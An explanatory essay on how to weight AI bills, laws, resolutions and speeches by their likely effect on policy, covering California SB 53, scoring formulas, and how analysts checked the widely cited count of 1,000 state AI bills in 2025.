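# Weighting AI bills, laws and speeches by their effect on policy

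## From a speech to an enforced law: the signals and how they differ

Governments respond to artificial intelligence (AI) with bills, laws, vetoes, hearings, resolutions, executive orders and speeches. Each is an attention signal, a public act that shows policymakers are paying attention to an issue. Journalists, lobbyists and researchers add up these signals to judge how much attention AI is getting. The simplest tally is a raw count, in which every signal counts as one. In a weighted total, each signal counts in proportion to its estimated effect on policy.

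The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 5085* (2026) declared March 30 through April 2 "AI Week", encouraged all citizens to learn about AI, and ordered a copy of the resolution sent to a technical college that was celebrating AI that week. House members introduced the resolution on February 4, 2026, and adopted it the same day. The record lists 124 sponsors, one for every seat in the chamber.

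California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took longer. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed on January 7, 2025 and enacted on September 29 (*California SB 53*, 2025). The law covers developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and assess catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation under California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2026).

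AI Week is a symbolic measure, meaning that it expresses a position without changing anyone's legal duties or budget. SB 53 is substantive because it contains mandates, which are legal duties on a named class of actors. A raw count gives each of them one point.

### Why people count political activity

Funders and researchers who choose among AI risks often ask how important a problem is, how far extra work would help, and how neglected it is, meaning how few resources it receives relative to its importance. Neglectedness matters because returns diminish. If every doubling of funding produces about the same amount of progress, the value of one more dollar is inversely proportional to the dollars already there. An extra dollar then does ten times as much good for a risk with $10 million behind it as for an equally important risk with $100 million. Someone who thinks the first risk already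 has $100 million will undervalue work on it by a factor of ten.

Effort on governance is hard to observe because nobody publishes the hours that legislators, agency lawyers and company compliance staff spend on a given risk. Bills are public, dated and searchable, so people use them as a stand-in for effort. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, a tracker from a firm that follows state bills for clients, treats the growing number of AI bills as a sign of high interest among policymakers. It adds that, on average, less than 15 percent of bills introduced by state lawmakers become law.

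That measures interest fairly well but is a shaky guide to neglectedness, since South Carolina's representatives were plainly interested in AI and did nothing to reduce any risk from it. A short list of bills on a risk also doesn't prove that governments are ignoring it, because one statute with duties and fines may do more than a hundred resolutions.

### The life of a state bill

**Drafting.** Anyone can supply the idea for a bill, as the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill* explains, but a legislator has to introduce it. Legislators with little staff support often take finished text from outside the legislature. The political scientist Hertel-Fernandez studied "model bills" from the American Legislative Exchange Council, which promotes pro-business state laws, and found strong support for the theory that the group fills this gap. Near-identical bills in several states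 may therefore reflect one organisation's drafting.

**Introduction.** The sponsor files the bill, a clerk numbers it, and chamber leaders refer it to a committee. This step takes the least effort. California lets each legislator introduce up to 35 bills per two-year session. According to Rhinehart's *Policy Dimensionality and Sponsorship Patterns*, members of Congress face few limits beyond the time and resources that drafting takes.

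**Committee.** Committee members study the bill and usually hold a public hearing. According to the Washington State Legislature's *How a bill becomes a law*, a committee can pass the bill with or without changes, replace it with a new version, reject it, or take no action. Taking no action is an easy way to stop a bill because nobody has to vote against it. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, reports that two North Carolina AI bills with enforcement provisions remain in committee and that legislators have not voted either down. After this stage, Washington bills go to a rules committee, which decides what the full chamber will vote on and can also take no action.

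Committee work can change a bill's likely effect as well as its chances of passing. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. A score based on an earlier text would not fit the amended bill.

Members debate the bill on the floor, may amend it again, and vote. If it passes, the other chamber repeats the process, and the two must agree on one text. Nebraska is the exception because it has only one chamber. An ordinary California bill needs 41 votes in the Assembly and 21 in the Senate. A bill that spends money or takes effect immediately needs 54 and 27.

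**Signature or veto.** The governor can sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. In both California and Washington, legislators can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Pass rates differ between states regardless of the bills' subject. In Washington, for example, the legislature reports a ten-year average of about 1,630 bills introduced and 320 passed each year, or roughly one in five.

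**Effective date and rulemaking.** Most California laws take effect on January 1 of the following year, as SB 53 did in 2026. If lawmakers have left details to an agency, it then drafts regulations, takes public comments and issues final rules, which can take a year or more. SB 53 left it to the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up the channels developers use to report incidents.

A fine has force only if someone can and will seek it. Under SB 53, only the state Attorney General can sue for the fine. Others who think a developer has broken the law can complain to that office.

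**Amendment or repeal.** Legislators can amend or repeal a law at any time, including before it takes effect. MultiState's *AI Takes Center Stage at State Legislative Gatherings* (July 2025) reported that Colorado lawmakers were preparing to amend the state's law on algorithmic discrimination, which was not due to take effect until 2026. They postponed the law that August.

Some AI rules skip most of this sequence because legislators put them inside larger bills. The same MultiState report describes budget bills in Wisconsin and Ohio that will require health insurers to disclose their use of AI in reviewing claims and schools to adopt AI policies. A search for bills with "artificial intelligence" in the title would miss both. In Congress, too, more bills now become law inside other measures than on their own, according to researchers at the Center for Effective Lawmaking.

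Enactment also doesn't settle how much a measure matters. Clinton and Lapinski, in *Measuring Significant Legislation, 1877 to 1948*, collected 21,741 federal statutes and checked which ones were listed as notable in nine sets of expert judgments, drawn from journals' annual reviews, histories and reference lists. Nearly 96 percent appeared in none, so a count of enacted laws consists mostly of statutes that none of these sources listed as notable. Clinton and Lapinski acknowledge that being mentioned is a rough test of importance, and a technical statute can matter a good deal to the few people it covers.

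### Executive orders and the European route

A governor or president can order government agencies to act without going through the legislature. Executive orders are fast, but they apply mainly to the government itself. In North Carolina, according to *Between Niti and Nyaya*, executive authority was enough to create oversight teams and inventories of the state's AI systems, but public enforcement and a right for individuals to sue would need the legislature. One member of the state's AI leadership council told the researchers that "there's probably not going to be legislative action", and gave that as the reason for an executive order. Orders are also easy to undo. President Biden signed a long order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

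The European Union has far fewer proposals to count because members of the European Parliament generally cannot introduce legislation. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts it, and Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then agree on a text. A regulation applies directly in every member state, while a directive leaves each country to write its own law. The AI Act is a regulation that the Commission proposed in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages after that. A Commission proposal therefore represents much more commitment than a bill in an American statehouse, so a combined count of the two has no clear meaning.

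### Signals outside the statute book

| Signal | What it costs its author | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or interview | Minutes or hours | Opinion; the speaker's later room for manoeuvre |
| Press release | A little staff time | News coverage |
| Resolution | Short drafting, often from a template, and a vote few oppose | The chamber's stated position; occasionally a study group |
| Hearing | Scarce committee time and staff preparation | The public record, the text of pending bills, promises from witnesses |
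| International declaration | Weeks or months of diplomacy | Shared vocabulary and later meetings |
| Executive order | Legal work and political capital | What agencies do, until a successor revokes it |
| Introduced bill | Drafting time, less with borrowed text | Nothing directly; it can supply text for a later law |
| Enacted statute | Months of bargaining, majorities and usually a governor's assent | Legal duties, budgets, penalties |

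Resolutions are the most likely to be miscounted as AI legislation, because they have numbers, sponsors and votes just as bills do. Many are routine courtesies. The late-January entries in the Rhode Island General Assembly's *The Official 2025 Resolution List* (2025) are largely condolences, congratulations and awareness days. Resolutions can also take almost no effort to draft, since officials can adopt ready-made text such as the *Sample Computer Science Education Week Proclamation/Resolution* from the education advocacy group CSforALL, which recognises an "Hour of AI". In 2023 California legislators adopted a resolution on AI regulation that AI had drafted, with a unanimous vote in the Assembly, according to Local News Matters' *California Legislature adopts AI-drafted resolution on regulating, leveraging AI use* (2023).

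Other resolutions make requests. In Louisiana House's *House Resolution No. 320* (2025), representatives "urge and request" that education agencies promote AI teaching, and Hawaii senators drafted a resolution addressed to Congress, Hawaii Senate's *Urging Congress to Begin a Discussion Considering the Benefits and Risks* (2023). These are closer to policy than AI Week is, but they belong in the same category because the recipients can ignore them.

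A single political act can also produce several records. In December 2025, Representative Christine Cockley filed a resolution condemning a federal executive order on state AI laws, and the Ohio House website published a press release about it the same day, *Rep. Cockley Files Resolution Opposing Trump Administration Overreach on AI Regulation* (2025). Counting both the resolution and the press release would count her objection twice.

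Study committees are harder to place between a speech and an enforced law because they impose no duties on companies, yet their members gather expertise and publish recommendations that legislators may use. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts 31 states that have set one up by legislation or executive order, and cites earlier research in which states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws. That could mean the committees help pass these laws, but it could equally mean that states already inclined to regulate create committees first.

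Hearings have a similarly indirect effect. A committee can question a company's executives in public and then revise a bill based on their answers, but a hearing with no bill behind it leaves the law unchanged. International declarations are even further from enforcement. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI, which led to further summits but did not bind the signatories to do anything.

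### Why legislators introduce bills they expect to fail

The classic account of position taking is Mayhew's *Congress* (1974), a study of how the wish for re-election shapes what members do. Position taking means publicly stating a judgment that some political audience will care about. The member only has to say something pleasing, and nothing has to happen afterwards. Mayhew's examples include floor speeches, newsletters and press releases. Highton and Rocca's *Beyond the Roll-Call Arena* (2005) adds sponsoring and cosponsoring bills, so introducing a bill can be position taking, as a speech can.

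Another is credit claiming, in which members try to persuade people that they personally got the government to do something good. Mayhew thought this worked best for small, local favours, because voters doubt that any one member was responsible for a big law. Credit claiming is a weaker explanation of bills that never pass, because they leave little to take credit for. It fits AI Week rather well, because a named college got official recognition and its representatives could say they had delivered it.

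*Message Legislation and the Politics of Virtue Signaling* (Gibbs, Crosson and Cameron, 2021) models why voters would pay attention to a bill that cannot pass. In the model, some legislators really want to change a law and others care mainly about staying in office, and voters cannot tell them apart. Every attempt to change the law takes time and will fail. The committed legislator therefore introduces just enough doomed bills that an indifferent one would not bother to match them.

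Suppose holding office is worth 100 units to a legislator, and sending the message raises the chance of re-election from 45 to 55 percent. The message is then worth 10 units. If each bill takes 4 units of effort, an uncommitted legislator would find two bills (8) worth faking but not three (12), so it takes three to be convincing. The committed legislator puts in 2 units more than the message is worth, and accepts that for the chance of being in office when the law can change. If the effort per bill falls to 1, the number needed rises to ten. In this model, template text and AI drafting would lead legislators to introduce more hopeless bills even though their commitment had not changed.

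Gibbs and colleagues then tested the idea on 1,007 bills from five Congresses. They classed a bill as hopeless if a politician whose agreement it needed had views at least as close to existing law as to the proposal. Most bills were hopeless, and members were more likely to sponsor hopeless ones on subjects that mattered to industries in their districts. The share of hopeless AI bills in the states could be quite different, because the sample covers only bills on which interest groups had taken a position, and because Congress has obstacles, such as the Senate filibuster, that most state legislatures lack.

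Counting bills can also miss changes in their content. According to *Governing through Gridlock*, a study of state legislatures, the number of bills introduced stays constant when different parties share control, but their content shifts significantly.

Bargaining is another motive. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) treats lawmaking as a negotiation in front of voters, in which Congress offers the president a bill to sign or veto and voters draw conclusions from what each side does. Legislators may then prefer a popular bill that the president will reject to a compromise that the president would accept. The tactic can backfire. In the survey experiment in *Who Gets Blamed When Congress and the President Collide?*, people who learned that Congress had provoked the veto were more likely to blame Congress for the failure.

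Bills can appeal to allies as well as voters. Gelman (2017), in *Rewarding Dysfunction*, examined the bills that reached the floor of Congress from 2003 through 2012 and found that interest groups reliably reward majorities for bringing up dead-on-arrival bills, which insiders know will fail. In a later Good Authority article, *House Democrats are sending dead-on-arrival bills to the Senate*, Gelman describes 226 of these bills and argues that party leaders also use them to settle internal disagreements before they have the power to legislate. Democrats passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act as a dead-on-arrival bill at the end of George W. Bush's presidency, and it was among the first laws President Obama signed, though most such bills never become law.

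A bill recorded as not passing can still become law as provisions of other bills. *More Effective Than We Thought* (Casas, Denny and Wilkerson, 2020) traced such bills in Congress and found lawmakers more productive than the usual count of enacted bills implies.

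## Choosing what the weighted total should measure

A bill that stalls under its own number and then becomes law inside a budget has taken up legislators' time, had some chance of changing policy, and may now bind somebody. Those are separate quantities, so anyone building a weighted total has to choose a target before assigning any weights:

- **Attention spent:** the time and agenda space that policymakers have used on the subject.
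- **Expected policy:** the change in legal duties likely to follow from the items, including bills still pending.
- **Binding policy:** the duties in force on the day of the count.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indexes, says that the type of variable (input, process or output) must match what the index is meant to measure. A hearing is an input to policy, and a legal duty in force is an output.

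The targets can give the same law very different weights. In the three months between its enactment and its effective date, SB 53 added nothing to binding policy but already deserved nearly its full weight in expected policy. The targets also need different lists of items. This year's bills and hearings are enough to measure this year's attention, but measuring binding policy requires every law still in force, including older ones that a tracker starting in 2025 will miss.

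A journalist asking whether legislators care more about AI than they did last year needs a total that measures attention spent, and a company's lawyer needs one that measures binding policy. A funder deciding where to put next year's money mostly needs a total that measures expected policy, because many pending bills will have passed or died by the time the money has any effect.

### When each item can count as one

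Equal weights are easiest to defend when the total is meant to measure attention spent. *The Comparative Agendas Project* (Baumgartner, Breunig and Grossman, 2019) describes how political scientists came to use them. For a 1993 book, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tracked nuclear power, pesticides and other topics through more than 22,000 media stories and 6,500 congressional hearings. They recorded the date and a few basic facts from each title or abstract, without reading the full text. The project that grew out of this work now covers more than a dozen countries, and its US branch holds records of over a million federal activities.

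The reasoning is that governments cannot deal with every problem at once. A committee that spends a morning on nuclear power cannot spend that morning on pesticides, so one hearing is a reasonable unit of attention, whatever it achieves.

That works only if the items take up roughly the same amount of attention. Agenda researchers help to ensure this by using databases that each cover every activity of one type, such as bills or prime ministers' speeches, as Baumgartner, Jones and Wilkerson (2011) describe in *Comparative Studies of Policy Dynamics*. Adding South Carolina's AI Week to a day-long hearing would mix types. Attention also varies within a type. Clinton and Lapinski measured congressional attention by the pages of the official record relating to each statute, and these ranged from 4 to 4,024. Where such data exist, pages or hours are better weights for attention than a weight of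 one per item.

An equal-weight count can also be informative about binding policy if the number of laws and their strength rise together. Arvanitopoulos, Bulian and colleagues (2026), in *Climate policy portfolios that accelerate emission reductions*, examined 3,917 climate policies in 43 countries from 2000 to 2022. The number of policies a country had was highly correlated with their strictness, and both were associated with faster falls in carbon dioxide emissions per unit of economic output. Each additional policy was associated with about 0.055 percent lower emissions per unit of output. These are associations, and they cover only policies that governments had adopted. They give little reason to trust a count of introduced AI bills, most of which will never become binding.

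### A formula for expected policy

For expected policy, the weight of a single item is:

weight = relevance × direction × probability of becoming binding × content score × enforcement discount

| Factor | Range | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0 to 1 | The degree to which the item addresses the risk under study |
| Direction | +1 or −1 | +1 if the item adds safeguards, −1 if it removes or blocks them |
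| Probability of becoming binding | 0 to 1 | The chance that the item takes legal effect; 1 for a law in force |
| Content score | 0 upwards | How much the text would change if everyone complied, compared with a reference law |
| Enforcement discount | 0 to 1 | The share of that effect left after delay, lack of money, court orders or weak enforcement; 1 means no reduction |

Take a bill that is half about the risk (0.5), adds safeguards (+1), has a 20 percent chance of passing (0.2), scores 8 for content and would keep three quarters of its effect in practice (0.75). Its weight is 0.6. If it becomes law unchanged, the probability rises to 1 and the weight to 3.

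For this target, the probability is the stage weight, the part of the weight that depends on how far the item has progressed. Analysts usually start from past passage rates to estimate it. To measure binding policy instead, the analyst sets the stage weight to 1 for a law in force and 0 for everything else.

Climate researchers have separated the number of policies from their strength. Schaffrin, Sewerin and Seubert (2015), in *Toward a Comparative Measure of Climate Policy Output*, combine the number of policy instruments with their intensity, which they assess using six measures, including objectives, scope, budget and implementation.

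### Which way a bill points

A raw count adds one whether a bill creates a safeguard or abolishes it. Agenda researchers accept this because both bills take up attention. Baumgartner and colleagues also explain that direction is hard to code across all of government. A minimum wage bill seems left-wing, for example, but it may lower the existing minimum or make it easier for employers to dismiss workers. In their early work on nuclear power and pesticides, Baumgartner and Jones did record whether each activity promoted or criticised the industry, but they stopped when they expanded to all congressional hearings. The project encourages researchers on narrower topics to add such codes themselves, and AI legislation is narrow enough for this.

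The minimum-wage example suggests comparing each bill with existing law. A $1 million fine for a safety violation scores +1 in a state with no fine and −1 in a state where it replaces a $10 million one. In a study of discrimination, Colorado's postponement of its algorithmic discrimination law scores −1, even though a raw count includes it as one more AI measure. A federal preemption bill scores −1 if it would block state safeguards without replacing them with equal ones. When a bill strengthens some rules and weakens others, the analyst can score each provision separately.

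Direction describes what a bill does to safeguards, not whether the change is wise. Someone who thinks a safeguard does more harm than good can still code it +1 and see a high total as bad.

Negative weights can hide activity and lead to double counting. A state with weights of +6 and −6 has the same net total as a state that did nothing, so it is better to publish the positive and negative sums as well as the net. If a state repeals a law worth 8, the analyst can either stop counting the law as binding policy or enter the repeal as −8. Doing both would leave the state at −8 when it should be back at zero.

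### Why the factors multiply

The formula gives a bill's expected effect, which is the chance that the bill becomes binding times the size of its effect if it does. That size is the bill's content multiplied by the share that survives in practice and the share that concerns the risk. If any of these factors is zero, the expected effect is zero.

Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them can rank laws in the wrong order. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026) compare 13 ways of combining scores and point out that under an arithmetic mean, a surplus in one dimension can fully offset a deficit in another. Suppose two laws are in force and fully relevant, so both score 1 for relevance and probability, and content is scored from 0 to 1 for this example. One law has strong content (0.9) that nobody enforces (0), and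 the other has weak content (0.3) that officials half enforce (0.5). Averaging the four scores gives 0.725 for the unenforced law and 0.70 for the enforced one. Multiplying them gives 0 and 0.15, which correctly ranks the enforced law higher.

Multiplying the factors can also give the wrong total, because they can depend on one another. Amendments often weaken strong bills before they pass, as when they cut SB 53's maximum fine. Suppose a bill scoring 10 for content has a 20 percent chance of passing, but half of that chance is for an amended version scoring 4. Multiplying 0.2 by 10 gives 2, while the correct figure is 0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.4. The content score should describe the text likely to pass, and the enforcement discount should likewise assume that the bill has passed.

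Adding is better when the parts work independently, as the duties in a law often do. A law that requires incident reports and published safety frameworks should earn points for each, and the lack of an audit requirement should not reduce its content score to zero. So it makes sense to add within the content score, multiply across the five factors, and add across items to get the total.

Poor data also distorts an average less than a product. If a cautious rater gives 0.8 to four factors that should each be 1, the average is 0.8 but the product is 0.41. An analyst with little evidence on a factor may do better to leave it out and say so than to multiply by a guess.

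### Ranks are not quantities

People often score laws from 1 to 5 on each factor and multiply the scores. Risk managers have long done the same with risk matrices, tables that turn ratings of frequency and severity into priority levels. Cox (2008) noted in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that organisations had widely adopted these matrices, but little research had rigorously checked whether they improve decisions.

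Multiplying scores requires a ratio scale. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses the psychologist Stevens's classification, in which an ordinal scale, such as school grades, only puts things in order. An interval scale, such as temperature, also gives meaningful differences, and a ratio scale, such as weight, gives meaningful ratios as well. On an ordinal scale, a content score of 4 is higher than a 3, but it doesn't imply twice the effect of a 2.

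Krisper lists several ways to number the same five levels from "very low" to "very high", including 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. Suppose one law has very high content and very low enforcement, while another has medium content and low enforcement. With the evenly spaced numbers, multiplying content by enforcement gives 5 for the first law and 6 for the second, so the second leads. With the doubling numbers, the same judgements give 16 and 8, so the first leads.

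The ranking can also reverse the order given by a known quantity. In an example Krisper takes from Cox, one fuel leak spills an ounce five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating, and the ten-pound spill would get a higher priority because its severity rating would be higher. Yet the leak with the smaller spills loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the other.

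Scores should be proportional to effects. If a content score of 10 means roughly ten times the effect of a score of 1, and 0 means no effect, multiplying scores makes sense even when the estimates are rough. If raters can rank laws by strength but can't say how much stronger one is than another, they should report only how many items fall in each category.

### One hundred weak bills against one strong law

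Suppose state A introduces 100 weak bills and state B passes one strong law, which is in force. All are fully relevant and add safeguards. Each weak bill scores 1 for content and has a 5 percent chance of passing, and the strong law scores 10. The enforcement discount is 0.8 for both states. Partway through state A's session, the totals are:

| Target | State A | State B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
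| Attention spent, one point per item | 100 | 1 | A |
| Expected policy | 100 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.8 = 4 | 1 × 10 × 0.8 = 8 | B |
| Binding policy | 0 | 8 | B |

State A leads by a hundred to one on attention but has no binding policy. That lead depends on weighting every bill and law equally. If each of state A's weak bills took 5 hours to copy from a template and state B's strong law took 1,000 hours to negotiate, state B would lead on attention too, by 1,000 hours to 500.

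The ranking by expected policy is the most fragile because it reverses if each weak bill has more than a 10 percent chance of passing. At 15 percent, state A leads by 12 to 8. This lead assumes that each weak law adds its full effect, which is doubtful if many of the bills repeat one another. State A ends up passing none of its bills, and its expected policy falls to zero once they can no longer become law, so any total for expected policy needs a date.

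### The objection that any weights are arbitrary

Nobody can prove that a strong law deserves a 10 and not a 6, so a sceptic may prefer to count every item equally. The political scientist Ginsberg counted federal statutes this way in the 1970s. As Clinton and Lapinski recount, he conceded that equal weighting ignored important differences, but found it hard to conceive of a systematic way to compare the importance of laws.

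The standard reply, made in the OECD handbook, is that equal weights are also weights. The handbook adds that equal weighting can disguise the lack of any statistical or empirical basis. A raw count of AI bills treats AI Week and SB 53 as equally important, which few people would defend. It also gives a legislature ten points instead of one for splitting a package into ten bills.

This reply shows that a raw count isn't neutral, but not that any particular set of unequal weights is better. Anyone can reproduce a raw count, and the analyst has fewer ways to steer the result. Five adjustable factors give a motivated analyst many ways to steer it, so readers should trust a weighted total only if its author fixes the scoring rules before seeing the totals, publishes every score, and tests whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. The OECD handbook similarly argues that the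 lack of an objective method does not invalidate an index if the whole process is transparent.

Evidence can also narrow the choice of weights. Clinton and Lapinski's statistical model treats each expert list as an imperfect measure of a law's importance and accounts for some lists being more selective than others. It also uses page counts from the official record to distinguish among laws that no list mentions. Congress passed more than 3,100 bridge bills in the period they studied. A simple average of the nine ratings gives them all zero, whereas the model places a 1908 act covering 23 bridges in the top 8 percent of statutes. Clinton and Lapinski still had to choose which lists and page counts to use, and historians have not yet had time to judge AI laws in this way.

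A component's stated weight can also differ from its actual influence on the total. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) compares the two for several indexes and finds them close in the 2010 Human Development Index, the United Nations measure of health, education and income. They could easily differ in a total for AI bills. If the probability of passage runs from 0.02 to 1 and the enforcement discount only from 0.5 to 1, the probability will mostly determine how the bills rank, even if the analyst considers enforcement just as important.

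Some comparisons hardly depend on the weights. If one bill is at least as strong as another on every factor, and stronger on one, no sensible scoring should rank the first one lower. In the two-state example, B leads on binding policy whatever positive score its law receives. Its lead on expected policy depends on the 10 to 1 ratio between strong and weak content and on the 5 percent chance of passage, so a critic should examine those two numbers.

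## Cleaning the count of AI bills

A careful weighting formula doesn't help if the list of bills is wrong. For US states, the usual starting point is a headline number, which in 2025 was "1,000 AI bills".

### Where the 1,000 came from

Frazier and Thierer (2025) announced in *1,000 AI Bills* on May 9 that legislators had introduced 1,000 AI bills in just over four months, almost eight a day. Kevin Frazier was a fellow at the University of Texas law school, and Adam Thierer worked at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. They wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws, meaning that federal law would displace them, or to pause new ones. Republicans in Congress were then trying to put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill, and R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* gave the same figure when setting out the case for it. Congress passed the budget bill in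 early July without the moratorium.

Frazier and Thierer called the bills "AI-related" and made clear that a few were federal. The law firm Goodwin soon dropped both qualifications in *Federal AI Moratorium Out, State AI Regulation Gold Rush In* (2025), published on July 8, which called them "AI regulatory bills" and described them all as state bills.

Many of the bills counted regulate nobody. Frazier and Thierer's total includes bills they wanted to pass. They praised bills to study how government uses AI, and "right to compute" bills in Montana and New Hampshire that protect the public's access to computing power.

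Their main argument doesn't depend on the total, though. They warned that if even a handful of states passed versions of New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill for frontier models, AI companies would need different auditors applying different standards in each state. Testing that argument requires knowing how many binding duties conflict. A count of introduced bills can't show this, because it also includes bills that would only create study committees.

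The habit continued in 2026, when David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, complained of "fifty different directions" and cited 1,200 state bills, a number close to one tracker's total for all of 2025. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported on December 1 that nearly every state with an active session had introduced bills to regulate AI. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, used this to call for a single national approach.

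### Adler's check

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, doubted the number. In *Has anyone done a breakdown of the various state-level AI bills* (2025) he asked how many of the bills were distinct, how closely they concerned AI, how hard they would be to comply with, and how many had passed. Someone pointed him to a list of about 200 state bills that a moratorium might displace, but it didn't answer those questions. Adler then went through the bills himself, read other people's analyses, and published the results in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”* (2025):

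- Roughly 40 percent of the bills did not seem to be really about AI.
- Of the rest, roughly 90 percent did not seem to place specific requirements on AI developers, and some would help the industry.
- Roughly 80 percent of state bills never become law.

Out of 1,000 bills, the first finding leaves 600 and the second leaves 60. Adler would be surprised if more than about 40 proposed bills a year mattered to frontier development, and he expects the vast majority of those to fail. If a fifth of the 40 passed, that would be eight laws.

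These are one reader's rounded judgements, and they depend on which bills he considered "really about AI" and which requirements he counted. Another reader might classify a bill on facial recognition differently. The second choice matters more because he counted only requirements on developers, so a strict rule for hospitals or landlords that use AI would not count.

Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) used a broader test in *The State of State AI*. They work at the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy non-profit backed by technology companies. They sorted 1,033 bills from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' membership body, by whether each would place obligations on industry. They report that 295 would and 685 would not. The other 53 bills are in neither group, so the share with obligations is between 29 and 34 percent.

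That is about five times Adler's 6 percent. Part of the gap must exist because Gluck and colleagues counted duties on deployers, the businesses that use AI systems in their work, and Adler did not. Someone studying frontier models would want a figure near Adler's, while a lawyer for a hospital chain would want the larger one. Most of the 1,000 bills would not regulate any AI developer on either test, and about two thirds would not regulate any company.

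Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and supports preemption, reached a similar view in August 2025. In Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* he called the 1,000 figure accurate but found only several dozen substantively regulatory bills. His agreement is stronger evidence than an opponent's would be, since a larger number would have helped his case for preemption. By January 2026 he had changed his assessment, writing in Hyperdimensional's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* that substantive bills on liability, pricing, chatbots and other subjects had become too numerous for him to cover individually. An analyst should not apply Adler's 2025 percentages to a 2026 list.

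### From 1,136 bills to four

MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) allows a count to run from introduction to legal duties. The figures are as of November 21, 2025.

| Step | Number | Share of bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 1,136 | 100% |
| Enacted | 136 | 12.0% |
| Enacted, with mandates on private developers or deployers | 26 | 2.3% |
| Enacted, with broad mandates on developers | 4 | 0.4% |

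MultiState reports that 10 percent of the bills were enacted, but 136 out of 1,136 is 12 percent. Recalculating percentages before quoting them can catch discrepancies like this.

The other 110 laws fall into three groups. There are 65 on deepfakes, which are AI-made images, audio or video of real people. Another 19 bind only public bodies, such as a California law that makes police disclose when AI wrote a report. The last 26 contain no mandates, and do things like set up a study group in Mississippi or allow tests of self-driving vehicles in Connecticut. (It is a coincidence that 26 laws also have private mandates. They are different laws.)

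Dropping the 110 makes sense for MultiState's audience, company compliance departments. But many of the deepfake laws among them create crimes or let victims sue, so they belong in a total of binding policy on AI misuse.

The count of 26 laws with private mandates is also a little uncertain. Gluck and colleagues list a Montana law that requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy, and a Connecticut law that requires impact assessments for some automated decisions, but neither is among MultiState's 26. A few of the 65 deepfake laws impose requirements on companies too. One in Texas gives apps and websites 72 hours to take down a sexual deepfake after a reasonable request.

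Of the 26, MultiState classes 15 as narrow mandates on deployers, covering subjects from health insurance to food delivery, and six as narrow mandates on developers, mostly about chatbots and false claims to be a health professional. One is a broad mandate on deployers, and it only extends the life of an existing Utah disclosure law until 2027. The remaining four are the broad developer mandates:

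- **SB 53**, the California frontier law, which is the only one of the four about catastrophic risk.
- **Texas HB 149**, which bans uses of AI such as encouraging self-harm or crime. Legislators removed many of its original duties on private companies before it passed.
- **California AB 853**, which from 2027 stops platforms from knowingly offering generative AI systems that lack required hidden labels.
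- **California AB 316**, which stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

AB 316 affects who wins a lawsuit after something has gone wrong, but doesn't require companies to do anything beforehand. A strict reader would therefore leave it out and count three broad mandates.

After the year ended, MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* raised the count of bills introduced to 1,208 and the count of laws to 144. New York's RAISE Act was among the late additions. The share enacted was still 12 percent. Of the 144 laws, 67 concerned deepfakes, 22 bound only public bodies, 27 had no mandates and 28 imposed mandates on the private sector. MultiState's public tracker lists 145 laws for the same year, so anyone who builds on such a source should save a dated copy.

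The picture is similar over a longer period. In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 AI-related state laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank on marriage and family life. Only 33, or 12 percent, regulate developers or deployers specifically, and they come from 12 states. Another 82 laws concern deepfakes and 43 concern budgets. If Hayden's test matches MultiState's, and 26 of the 33 laws date from 2025, then only seven of the 140 laws from the two earlier years regulated AI companies, and the share rose from 5 percent in those years to 19 percent in 2025. Hayden may have used a stricter test, so the rise is uncertain, but a three-year average could easily hide one.

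Hayden uses the low count to deny that a dangerous "patchwork" of state laws exists. The institute accepts federal preemption in principle but objects to broad versions that would stop states from protecting children more strongly. A small number therefore helps its case, just as the figure of 1,000 helped the moratorium's supporters. Hayden also infers from these laws what Americans want. That inference is weaker because, as Hayden concedes, enactment reflects lobbying as well as public opinion.

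### Why trackers disagree

For 2025, published counts of state AI bills range from 56 to more than 1,200. *Debunking The Deregulators* (Winters and Weiland, 2025) gives two of them, drawn from a Vanderbilt University database that aims to include everything and a much narrower tracker from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy staff. Winters and Weiland wrote it for the Consumer Federation of America, which opposed the moratorium. Brookings, a think tank, kept its own list. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports the count of laws from New York University's Center on Technology Policy, an academic group that Brennen directs.

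| Count for 2025 | Scope | Bills | Laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiState | Broad, full year | 1,208 | 144 |
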